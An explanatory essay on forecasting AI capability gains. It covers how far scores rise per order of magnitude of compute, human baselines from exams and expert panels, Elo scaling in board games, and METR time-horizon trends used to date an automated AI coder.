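GPT-3.5 is at the 0th percentile of those who passed, so it has no finite z-score, but the scores themselves can still be compared. Martínez's curve for first-timers has an SD of about 35 points, so the 85-point gain is 2.4 SDs. Removing everyone below 270 reduces the SD to about 24 points, and the same gain becomes 3.5 SDs. A slope measured against qualified lawyers would be almost 50% steeper than one measured against first-timers.

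The spread of scores within a professional group can be narrow. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) tested the two models on an exam for plastic surgeons in training. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 78%, which placed them at the 3rd and 97th percentiles of 1,255 residents. That is a gain of 3.8 SDs, so one SD among the residents is only about 7 percentage points. The average gain was 1.2 SDs on Greenblatt's five exams, most of which test a much broader population.

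### What a small panel can support

Benchmark developers can rarely recruit 1,255 specialists. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests how well models predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, used a separate panel to represent experts and matched each member's field to the questions. The published percentages by degree (74.4% doctorates, 17.9% master's and 7.7% bachelor's) are consistent with a panel of 39 people. The percentages by subject imply 19 biologists, 13 chemists and 7 physicists.

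Medical comparisons are often even smaller. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of AI in cancer care, found that researchers compared each model with an average of 12 clinicians (range 1 to 109).

If a panel is a random sample of n people from a profession, its best member outranks, on average, n/(n + 1) of the profession. The table gives this fraction as a z-score.

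| People tested | Average percentile of the best | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83rd | 1.0 |
| 12 | 92nd | 1.4 |
| 30 | 97th | 1.8 |
| 100 | 99th | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.9th | 3.1 |
| 30,000 | 99.997th | 4.0 |

A sample of 30 experts typically includes nobody more than 1.8 SDs above the mean. A model that outscores all 30 could still be below that level, because a model at the 90th percentile of the profession would beat 30 randomly chosen members about 4% of the time.

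A forecaster can still measure how far a model is above the best expert by subtracting the panel's mean from the model's score and dividing by the panel's SD. But a panel of 30 people gives an estimate of the SD that is only accurate to within about 25% either way, so a model that is truly 4 SDs above the mean could easily be measured at 3 or 5. The same error affects the slope. Even with perfect compute figures, a true slope of 1 SD per OOM could be measured as anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3.

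Those ranges also assume that expert skill follows a bell curve, in which about one person in 30,000 is at least 4 SDs above the mean. In a somewhat heavier-tailed distribution (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), it is about one in 560. Thirty scores would usually be too few to tell which distribution was right, but the choice affects the estimate. A model 4 SDs above the mean would be at the 99.997th percentile of the bell curve but the 99.8th of the t distribution, which Φ⁻¹ would convert to a z-score of only 2.9.

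### Tests made to rank people

A larger panel doesn't help if the test measures different things in people and in models. Exam writers want questions that separate candidates, so they tend to leave out questions that every candidate would get right. Models can fail at things that nearly all candidates can do, and an exam that omits those things overstates how well such models would do the job.

Compared with people who passed the bar exam, GPT-4 is at the 69th percentile on multiple choice, the 15th on essays and the 45th overall. The gap between the two halves is 1.5 SDs. Martínez expects people's scores on the halves to be highly correlated, so a person's overall rank should be a reasonable guide to both, but GPT-4's overall rank is a poor guide to either. The essay result is uncertain because the graders compared the model's essays with representative good answers and didn't report using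 a formal rubric.

Bean and colleagues give another example from the AIME mathematics competition. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, because contestants can't use calculators. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how it would handle similar problems with larger numbers. Exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, though small changes in wording can alter a model's answer.

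Reusing exams makes it more likely that a model has seen the questions in training. Even when the questions are new, people and models take the test under different conditions. Martínez points out that the bar exam is closed-book for people, while a model was trained on so much text that it effectively takes the exam open-book. UK Biobank, a large health study, gives participants two minutes to answer 13 reasoning questions. Some of the spread in their scores comes from how quickly they read and think, so a model that answers almost instantly has an advantage unrelated to the difficulty of the questions.

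Models can also receive help that candidates don't. Martínez tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice section with a bare instruction and with a prompt that included worked examples. The estimated scores were 150 and 164, the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-timers, so changing only the prompt raised the score by 0.8 SDs.

Human comparisons can still be informative. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, the same items tend to be hard for both people and language models. Where the order of difficulty is similar, a model that moves up the human distribution is probably gaining the skill that separates high-scoring people from low-scoring ones. A forecaster can check whether the order is similar by comparing human and model success rates, but only if the benchmark's developers have published human results for each question.

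### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest remedy is to publish the data researchers have already collected, which adds little to the cost of the test. A developer who has paid 30 experts can release each person's score, their answers to each question, and how they were recruited, with identifying details removed. Romero and colleagues found that public human results for individual questions, with detailed demographics, are unusual.

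Rated competitions cost an AI developer even less, because thousands of people enter for their own reasons and the organisers keep writing new problems. The new problems protect against memorisation, and the many entrants keep the reference population large. But competitions exist only for some skills. There is no equivalent of Codeforces for running a laboratory or deciding which experiment to try next. Contestants may also differ from working professionals.

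Developers could make better use of small panels by linking tests. Suppose 30 experts take a new, hard benchmark and an older test that 10,000 graduates have taken. On the older test, the experts average 1.5 graduate SDs above the graduates, and their SD is half as large. If both tests measure the same skill, a model that scores 2 expert SDs above the expert average on the new benchmark is 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5 graduate SDs above the average graduate. The model takes only the new benchmark, so it doesn't matter if it has memorised the older test. But linking can't show how far the expert range extends, because it still relies on 30 people to estimate the experts' spread.

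Giving the same people several benchmarks would test whether a single scale makes sense. Models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, but nobody knows whether those benchmarks would rank people consistently. Paying 30 people $100 an hour to spend four hours on each of ten benchmarks would cost $120,000, before recruitment and administration.

Whom to recruit depends on the forecast. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. This sample suits a comparison across everyday abilities, but it would contain too few AI researchers to show how close a model is to the best of them.

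Romero and colleagues try to avoid testing more people by asking language models to adjust existing results. They start from tests such as PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, and ask a model to estimate how the world's population would do on each question. Each question then gets a difficulty level for each of 18 abilities, and each extra level divides the expected share of people who succeed by a factor that is fixed for each ability. The researchers estimate this factor to be about 5 for knowledge and 17 for attention, so one level is a much bigger step for attention than for knowledge.

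They tested the method by giving the models a subgroup's success rates and asking them to estimate those of the full sample. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The adjusted TIMSS rates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted rates reached about 0.83, so the adjustment made the ranking of questions worse. No data exist to check an estimate for the whole world.

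One objection to all these remedies is that developers couldn't afford a large enough human panel for hard benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions. If 30 specialists answered each one, taking half an hour at $100 an hour, the panel would cost $3.75 million. Observing people about 3 SDs above the mean would require roughly 1,000 specialists per question, at a cost of $125 million, and some fields don't have 1,000 specialists. Models might also saturate the exam before the panel finished.

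A developer can cut the cost by testing people on a sample of the questions. With 100 questions instead of 2,500, the panel of 30 per question would cost $150,000, though the choice of questions would add an error of about 5 points to a score of 50%. Sampling doesn't fix the shortage of specialists or a bias in how the organisers built the exam. They rejected questions that existing models could answer but didn't apply the same filter to people. Those models therefore score low partly by design, and the next generation's gain looks larger than it would on unfiltered questions.

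On the hardest problems, most experts may score close to zero, so the SD would be a poor measure of how much their skill differs. A model that solved a third of the problems could score ten SDs above the mean just because the human scores were bunched together. On such tests, a forecaster may learn more from measuring how long a specialist needs to solve each problem, which requires a few people per question instead of a thousand.

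## Games, brain size and skill above the best human

Even with a panel of a thousand specialists, the human scores go no higher than the best member's. In board games, the rating scale can extend past the best human because programs can play one another, and a program that beats the world champion may still lose to a stronger program.

Most board games use Elo ratings, which predict a result from the difference d between two players' ratings:

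expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as a half. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) writes the Elo rating as r = 400 × log10(γ), where γ is a player's strength and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. Every extra 400 points therefore multiplies the odds by ten.

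### AlphaGo Zero

Greenblatt takes one of his steepest estimates from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that the program started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt reads two points off the learning curve. After 15 hours the program had about 2400 Elo, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human, and after 40 hours it had about 4000, somewhat above the best human.

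To convert those ranks into SDs, Greenblatt assumes that between 100,000 and a million people play Go. Among 100,000 players, the 1,000th best is 2.3 SDs above the mean and the best is 4.3, a gap of 1.9 SDs. Among a million, the gap is 1.7 SDs. If the hardware ran at a constant rate, training compute grew by a factor of 2.7, or 0.43 OOMs, between hour 15 and hour 40. The slope is then 3.9 to 4.5 SDs per OOM, and he puts it at about 4.

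He lowers this to a range of 2 to 4, mainly because both points come from one training run. Developers usually reduce the size of the training updates as a run proceeds, which can make late progress look misleadingly fast. The network may also have been the wrong size for the amount of training. DeepMind's second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days, and it seems to have needed more compute than the first to reach 2400 and to reach 4000.

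The two runs allow a crude check. The second run played 29 million games with a network twice as large and the same amount of search per move, so it used about 12 times the compute of the first. The World Economic Forum (2017) gives final ratings of more than 4,000 for the three-day version and almost 5,200 for the 40-day version. The gain is at most about 1,100 Elo per OOM, compared with nearly 3,800 between hours 15 and 40. The comparison between runs lies entirely above the human range, where gains may be smaller, and this could explain much of the difference. The thinking time per move may also have differed.

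Greenblatt also suspects that the slope would be closer to 1 SD per OOM without search. AlphaGo Zero normally simulates many continuations before choosing a move. Silver and colleagues measured the 40-day version at 5,185 Elo with this search and 3,055 when it simply played the first move its network suggested. Ke Jie, then the best human player, had about 3,700. If the ratings are comparable, search took the program from about 650 points below the best human to almost 1,500 above. It's unclear whether the program with search or without it is the better analogy for a language model.

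### Controlled runs on Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how skill at Hex changes with compute, in an experiment that AlphaGo Zero's learning curve can't replace. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 models by AlphaZero's self-play method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying network size and training length. He saved 2,800 snapshots, rated them by playing them against one another, and took the best rating at each level of compute.

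On every board, the best rating stays flat at first, then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and levels off at perfect play. The line rises by 500 Elo per OOM. In terms of strength, this is a power law:

γ ∝ C^(500/400) = C^1.25

Doubling a player's compute adds about 150 Elo points, which gives it a 70% chance of beating an opponent with half as much. Jones rounds this to two thirds and notes that the odds would be the same in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also reports power laws for Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers, over at least part of the range.

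Jones set perfect play at zero Elo and did not test human players, so his slope has no direct equivalent in SDs. Greenblatt's figures for Go imply about 840 Elo per SD near the top of the human range. At that rate, Jones's slope of 500 Elo per OOM would be about 0.6 SDs per OOM, far below the 2 to 4 that Greenblatt takes from AlphaGo Zero. This conversion is uncertain because human ratings may be more or less spread out in Hex than in Go. Still, the sevenfold gap between 500 and 3,800 Elo per OOM is a good reason to distrust a slope taken from the middle of one run.

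Jones also measured how far training can replace search. With ten times as much training compute, a Hex program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the compute during play. Ord estimated that extra training saves much less compute at inference for reasoning models.

### Decades to cross the human range

At 4 SDs per OOM, a program would go from beginner to champion in about 2 OOMs, but chess and Go programs needed far more. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates beginner-level chess to 1957, on weak evidence, and superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, against Garry Kasparov's 2851. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that Go programs passed beginners by 1987 and the best player in 2017. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially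 More) Computing Power*, collected data on how much computing power programs used during play.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Years from beginner to superhuman | about 49 | more than 30 |
| Yearly growth in computing power | 38% (0.14 OOMs) | 100% (0.3 OOMs) |
| Growth while crossing the range | about 7 OOMs | about 9 OOMs or more |
| Elo per OOM, fitted across programs | 242 | 246 |

In a population of a million, the worst and best players are about 9.5 SDs apart. That gap averages at most 1.4 SDs per OOM over 7 OOMs for chess, and 1.1 over 9 OOMs for Go. A closer estimate for chess uses the average player's rating, which is about 1500. If the best of a million players is rated 2882, Magnus Carlsen's record, one SD averages about 290 points, so 242 points is 0.8 SDs.

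Chess also offers an explanation for the straight line. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine, perhaps by ten in a simple case. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) cites an experiment in which each extra move of depth added about 200 rating points. Equal gains in rating therefore require equal multiples of compute.

These are slopes per OOM of raw computing power, and part of the gain came from better programs. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess ratings. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which tested versions of the program Stockfish at different speeds, estimates that compute contributed only 30–50% of progress. The two figures are compatible if hardware and algorithms improved together, because a fit to computing power alone would then include the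 gains from better algorithms. Counting better algorithms as extra compute would reduce the slope of 242 points per OOM to between 70 and 120, or 0.25 to 0.4 SDs. This may be too low for early chess programs, since IBM's Deep Blue team expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed.

Go programs gained 84 Elo a year on average, but progress wasn't steady. The AlphaGo series gained about 2,000 points in the two years from the version that beat the European champion to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero played on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while an earlier version used 48, so the hardware used in play doesn't explain the jump. If the new algorithms were worth several orders of magnitude of effective compute, a modest Elo gain per order of magnitude could have produced it.

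### Tenfold larger brains

Greenblatt's highest estimate comes from people. He takes an SD of brain volume to be about 12%, and says that people whose brains are one SD larger have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher. Multiplying by 1.12 about 20 times gives a factor of ten, so a tenfold increase is 20 SDs of brain size:

20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ per OOM

This treats brain volume as a measure of training compute. Several other assumptions are at least as plausible.

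| Assumption | SDs of IQ per OOM of compute |
|---|---|
| Compute is proportional to brain volume | 6 |
| Volume corresponds to model size, and training data grow with it | 3 |
| Compute grows as volume^1.5 | 4 |
| Compute grows as the square of volume | 3 |

The second row follows from the finding that developers should increase model size and training data in proportion. A tenfold larger model then takes a hundred times the compute, so one OOM of compute allows only half an OOM of size. The last two rows account for the possibility that larger brains have more connections per unit of volume. In the intermediate case, a brain 12% larger has about 19% more connections. Greenblatt gives 5 SDs for that case, but 0.3 / log10(1.19) is about 4.

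A brain ten times larger also does ten times as much computation whenever it thinks, while using ten times the compute to train an AI model typically only about triples the compute needed to run it. Allowing for this difference, Greenblatt prefers an estimate of 4 to 5 SDs for a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

All of these estimates depend on brain size causing the difference in IQ. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways, and harmful mutations may do both. If shared causes accounted for half of the association, every estimate in the table would halve. A difference of 0.3 SD in IQ per SD of brain size means that brain size accounts for only 9% of the variation in IQ. The extrapolation is also very long, since people three SDs above the mean have brains only about twice as large as those of people three SDs below it.

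The brain comparison may also understate the gain from scaling AI, because a developer can increase data along with model size, whereas people with larger brains don't get proportionally more experience. Greenblatt gives the comparison little weight, but it still raises his overall estimate above the roughly 1 SD per OOM that he gets from language models' exam and contest results.

A forum argument based on IQ tests gives an estimate of about 3 SDs per OOM without using brain size. AI systems typically go from solving 10% of a benchmark to 90% over about one OOM of effective compute. On a typical IQ question, the share of people who answer correctly goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If the two curves describe the same thing, one OOM corresponds to 50 points, or 3.3 SDs at 15 points per SD. The 90 points between −3 and +3 SDs would then span a little under 2 OOMs.

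The weak step is matching the two widths. A benchmark's width partly reflects its developers' choices, because they mix easy and hard questions to keep models from reaching the ceiling too soon. Even the argument's proponent gives a range of 25 to 100 points per OOM, or 1.7 to 6.7 SDs. AI systems' scores on one IQ test with unpublished questions have risen by only 15 to 20 points a year, or about 1 SD per OOM at 1.2 OOMs a year. The proponent thinks this estimate is too low, because models are much better at some kinds of question than others and so cross the range of a mixed test slowly.

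### Rank or standard deviations?

Even a good slope within the human range doesn't determine what happens at the top of it. Greenblatt considers two models. In the rank model, each OOM divides the share of people who are better than the AI by 20. In the SD model, each OOM adds 1.2 SDs:

rank model: share ahead = initial share / 20^x

SD model: z = initial z + 1.2 × x

Here x is the number of OOMs. In both, part of each OOM also goes to running three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed.

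Each additional SD of skill improves rank by a larger factor than the one before. The table extends Greenblatt's example of a profession of 2 million people to skill levels above its best member.

| Position | Rank | Improvement in rank over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000,000 | |
| +1 SD | 317,000 | 3-fold |
| +2 SDs | 45,500 | 7-fold |
| +3 SDs | 2,700 | 17-fold |
| +4 SDs | 63 | 43-fold |
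| +5 SDs | best of about 2 Earths | 110-fold |
| +6 SDs | best of about 500 Earths | 290-fold |
| +7 SDs | best of about 400,000 Earths | 770-fold |

"Earths" here means imaginary copies of the whole profession. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably reaches its limit between 7 and 9 SDs, barring genetic engineering, so even a vast number of Earths might not produce anyone better than that.

A gain of 1.2 SDs improves rank by a factor of about 20 only when it starts near +1.5 SDs, as in the move from +1.5 to +2.7. The next table starts both models at +1.5 SDs.

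| OOMs added | Rank model | SD model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rank 134,000 (+1.5 SDs) | rank 134,000 (+1.5 SDs) |
| 1 | rank 6,700 (+2.7) | rank 6,900 (+2.7) |
| 2 | rank 330 (+3.6) | rank 96 (+3.9) |
| 3 | rank 17 (+4.3) | best of 3 Earths (+5.1) |
| 4 | roughly the best person (+4.9) | best of 3,400 Earths (+6.3) |

Below +1.5 SDs, the rank model instead predicts more progress per OOM than the SD model. One OOM takes an AI from the median to rank 50,000 in the rank model, but only to rank 230,000 in the SD model. Greenblatt proposes the rank model only for systems already in roughly the top quarter of a profession.

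He expects the rank model to be more accurate around the best humans, because AI has taken longer to pass through that part of the range than the SD model predicts. Beyond the best human, he thinks the rank model predicts progress that is too slow. His example is the best Go program developers could now train with 10^25 FLOP. He guesses that it would be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude of effective compute past the first program to beat the best human, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

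In the rank model, 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) correspond to the best of 8,000 Earths, and 8 OOMs to the best of 26 billion. Reaching the best of a billion Earths takes almost 7 OOMs in the rank model and 3 in the SD model. The example therefore favours the SD model unless the true gap is near the top of Greenblatt's range. This comparison also depends on his judgement of how the hypothetical program would play.

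AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was about 1,500 points above Ke Jie's. The 1,000th best player was 1,300 points below Ke Jie, a gap of 1.7 to 1.9 standard deviations (SDs). If an SD is worth the same number of points at levels no human has reached, AlphaGo Zero was only about 2 SDs better than Ke Jie. That would make it about as good as the best player from tens or hundreds of thousands of Earths. A program trained on 10^25 FLOP could be much stronger.

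### Are the steps equal?

Describing a trend as a constant slope suggests that each SD, or each index point, is the same amount of ability. Sceptics object that test scores only rank people and models. A higher-scoring model is probably better, but the size of the gap depends on choices made in building the scale.

In the classical method of scoring IQ, test developers rank people by raw score, fit the ranks to a bell curve and set the SD at 15 points. The gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 by construction. Stretching the top of the scale would preserve everyone's rank but change how gaps there compare with gaps lower down. The SD-per-OOM method uses the same bell-curve scaling when it applies Φ⁻¹ to a percentile.

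The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on its S-curve in the same way. Other curves could fit the benchmark scores about as well while spacing the models differently. The index also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models more sharply than older ones, so if their shapes differ as well, some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from the tests. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. Rank order is not a scale of equal steps, since a company could raise its next model's rank by a hundred places just by releasing a hundred small upgrades first.

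The choice of scale can determine whether progress looks steady or explosive. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. This rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that gain was larger than all earlier progress in AI, while on a logarithmic scale it was 1.3 doublings.

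The objection applies least to Elo ratings, because an extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by 1.8 against any opponent, if the rating model holds. But equal steps in winning odds may not be equal steps in skill. Strong chess programs beat people largely because they avoid clear mistakes, and they draw with one another so often that organisers start their games from unbalanced positions. The ratings of the best programs therefore depend partly on which positions the organisers choose. The link between winning odds and skill is even weaker outside games. For example, a model that beats a rival in 99.9% of programming contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

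Defenders of these scales can reply that a forecaster doesn't need a true unit of ability. Early thermometers faced a similar problem, since mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently and nobody had a correct scale to compare them with. A scale is useful if it predicts things people care about. IQ meets that standard moderately well, because it helps predict school results and job performance. For AI, the equivalent test would be whether equal gains in SDs keep bringing similar gains in some outcome, such as the share of paid work a system can complete.

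Some outcomes already come in natural units, and Thompson and colleagues related several of them to computing power. At the American weather service, the error in three-day temperature forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in computing power. A straight line against the logarithm of compute is therefore not just an artefact of how people build tests. Such a line can't continue forever, though. At BP, the share of exploratory wells that found oil rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase, after the researchers removed the trend over time, and that share can't exceed 100%.

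Outcomes are hardest to predict above the best human, where there are no people to learn from. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess programs past a certain strength can already beat any human, so further gains in rating stop mattering against human opponents. For other kinds of work, Greenblatt suggests starting from the difference between good professionals and the best ones, which appears to be large in AI research. He warns, however, that returns could fall off sharply just beyond the human range, even if they show no sign of slowing within it.

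## Timeline forecasts: dating the arrival of automated coding and research

To predict when AI will gain a capability, a forecaster has to decide where that capability lies on some scale and how fast AI is approaching that point. Forecasters can estimate the speed from past data. But nobody knows how much effective compute AI would need to do a software engineer's job, or what benchmark score would show that it could, and timeline forecasts disagree largely because forecasters make different assumptions about these thresholds.

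### A threshold from the loss law

Epoch AI's 2023 forecast of transformative AI uses the Direct Approach, which builds on the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The method estimates how much compute a model would need before a judge could no longer tell its scientific papers from an expert's. Epoch AI considers writing such papers a strong candidate for a task that would transform the economy if AI could do it.

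The law's minimum loss, E, belongs to a perfect predictor of human text. A model's excess loss, L − E, therefore measures how much evidence each token gives that a machine wrote it. An ideal judge adds up this evidence until the odds are convincing, and a human judge needs more text to get there:

ideal judge's tokens = ln(odds) / (L − E)

human judge's tokens = slowdown × ideal judge's tokens

Suppose the human judge wants odds of 9 to 1 and the model must escape detection for 20,000 tokens, near the middle (on a log scale) of Epoch AI's range of 2,000 to 222,000. With Epoch AI's median slowdown of 53, the ideal judge would need about 380 tokens, which allows an excess loss of about 0.006. Reaching that loss takes roughly 10^34 FLOP under Epoch AI's constants for the loss law. The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, more than two orders of magnitude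 less.

The slowdown factor is the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch AI had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges spot machine text, so it polled its own staff. The 15th percentile of their answers was about 10 and the 85th was 290. Excess loss falls so slowly with compute that this thirtyfold range changes the compute requirement by almost 10 OOMs, or eight years of growth at 1.2 OOMs a year. The estimate also has other weaknesses. A paper can read like an expert's and still be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to internet text rather than scientific writing, and 10^34 FLOP is more than seven OOMs beyond the largest training runs of 2025.

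Epoch AI treats this compute estimate as an upper bound, because developers may find a method that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore multiplies the estimate's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. The forecast then has a median of 2029, a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Epoch AI presents these dates as an extrapolation, not as its overall view.

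### METR's time horizon

Since 2025, many forecasters have instead used METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks it can complete. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, 66 of the original tasks take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, while others are research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours.

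METR pays people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a logistic curve, an S-curve in the logarithm of human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time for a task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the length at which the system succeeds half the time. If k is 1, the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have these horizons at stricter thresholds:

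| Success rate required | Odds of success | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 minutes |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. The objection matters more for what a system can do now than for the growth rate. If k stays the same, the 80% horizon in this example always trails the 50% horizon by two doublings, or eight months if horizons double every four months.

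METR calibrates its horizon scale to how long people take to complete tasks, so a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the system works for 16 hours. The scale also doesn't measure the spread of human skill, so a horizon doesn't show whether the system is better than the median programmer or the best one.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces the growth in time horizons from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

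Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. Recent growth has been faster. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, puts the recent pace at tenfold a year. Many forecasters now use a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

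### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR needs tasks that a system usually completes and tasks that it usually fails to estimate the system's time horizon. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR could set only a loose upper limit on its horizon, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from 5 to 66 hours takes about 15 months. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

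Longer tasks cost more to build and to test on people. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

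The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people completed. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

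Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem for a forecast. METR seems to have used stronger programmers for its longer tasks. This would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional and hide some of the growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human sample is too small and unrepresentative to support the conclusions people draw from it.

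Each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal step in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so growth rates measured from the start of 2024 may be somewhat too high.

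### Extending the trend to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In December 2025 it published the AI Futures Model, which uses METR's trend to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. An automated coder is an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this milestone as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

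The forecaster first has to choose the horizon such a system would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the system would need a horizon of 100 years. His colleague Eli Lifland estimates about 130 years. That figure is best understood as a point far along METR's trend line, where success on tidy benchmark tasks might carry over to all the work of a real staff, rather than as the length of an actual assignment. The table shows how much the choice matters, starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours and counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

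| Horizon required | Doublings | Time at 4 months each | Time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.4 | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 1 year | 7.0 | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 130 years | 14.0 | 4.7 years | 8.2 years |

Like any trend over time, this line can't account for a change in the growth of compute or research effort. The AI Futures Model can, because it plots METR's horizons against effective compute instead of dates. To do this, it estimates how much effective compute human researchers would have had available at each past date. If horizons double every seven months while effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, for instance, each OOM brings about 1.4 doublings, and 14 doublings take about 10 OOMs.

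The model extends this second trend to the chosen horizon to find how much effective compute an automated coder requires. It assumes that AI can do all coding tasks at that level, and it fits the share of tasks that weaker systems can do to an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. The date then depends on how quickly effective compute grows. A shortage of chips or money delays the date, while AI systems that speed up research bring it forward.

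The forecast date depends as much on whether the doubling time changes as on its current length. Suppose a system with a 16-hour time horizon needs 14 more doublings, and the first takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the wait is 4.7 years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is 2.6 years, and if each takes 10% more, it is 9.3 years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that the parameter controlling how doubling times change in the AI Futures Model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value.

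The AI Futures Project prefers a trend that speeds up. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which can't happen with steady doubling. But that doesn't imply the speed-up has already begun. Kokotajlo noted in December 2025 that other benchmarks had also accelerated in 2024, including some where there was no reason to expect it, and that developers had just started to scale up reinforcement learning. With his settings, the accelerating trend gave 2029 and steady doubling gave 2034, or 2030 with the recent four-month doubling time.

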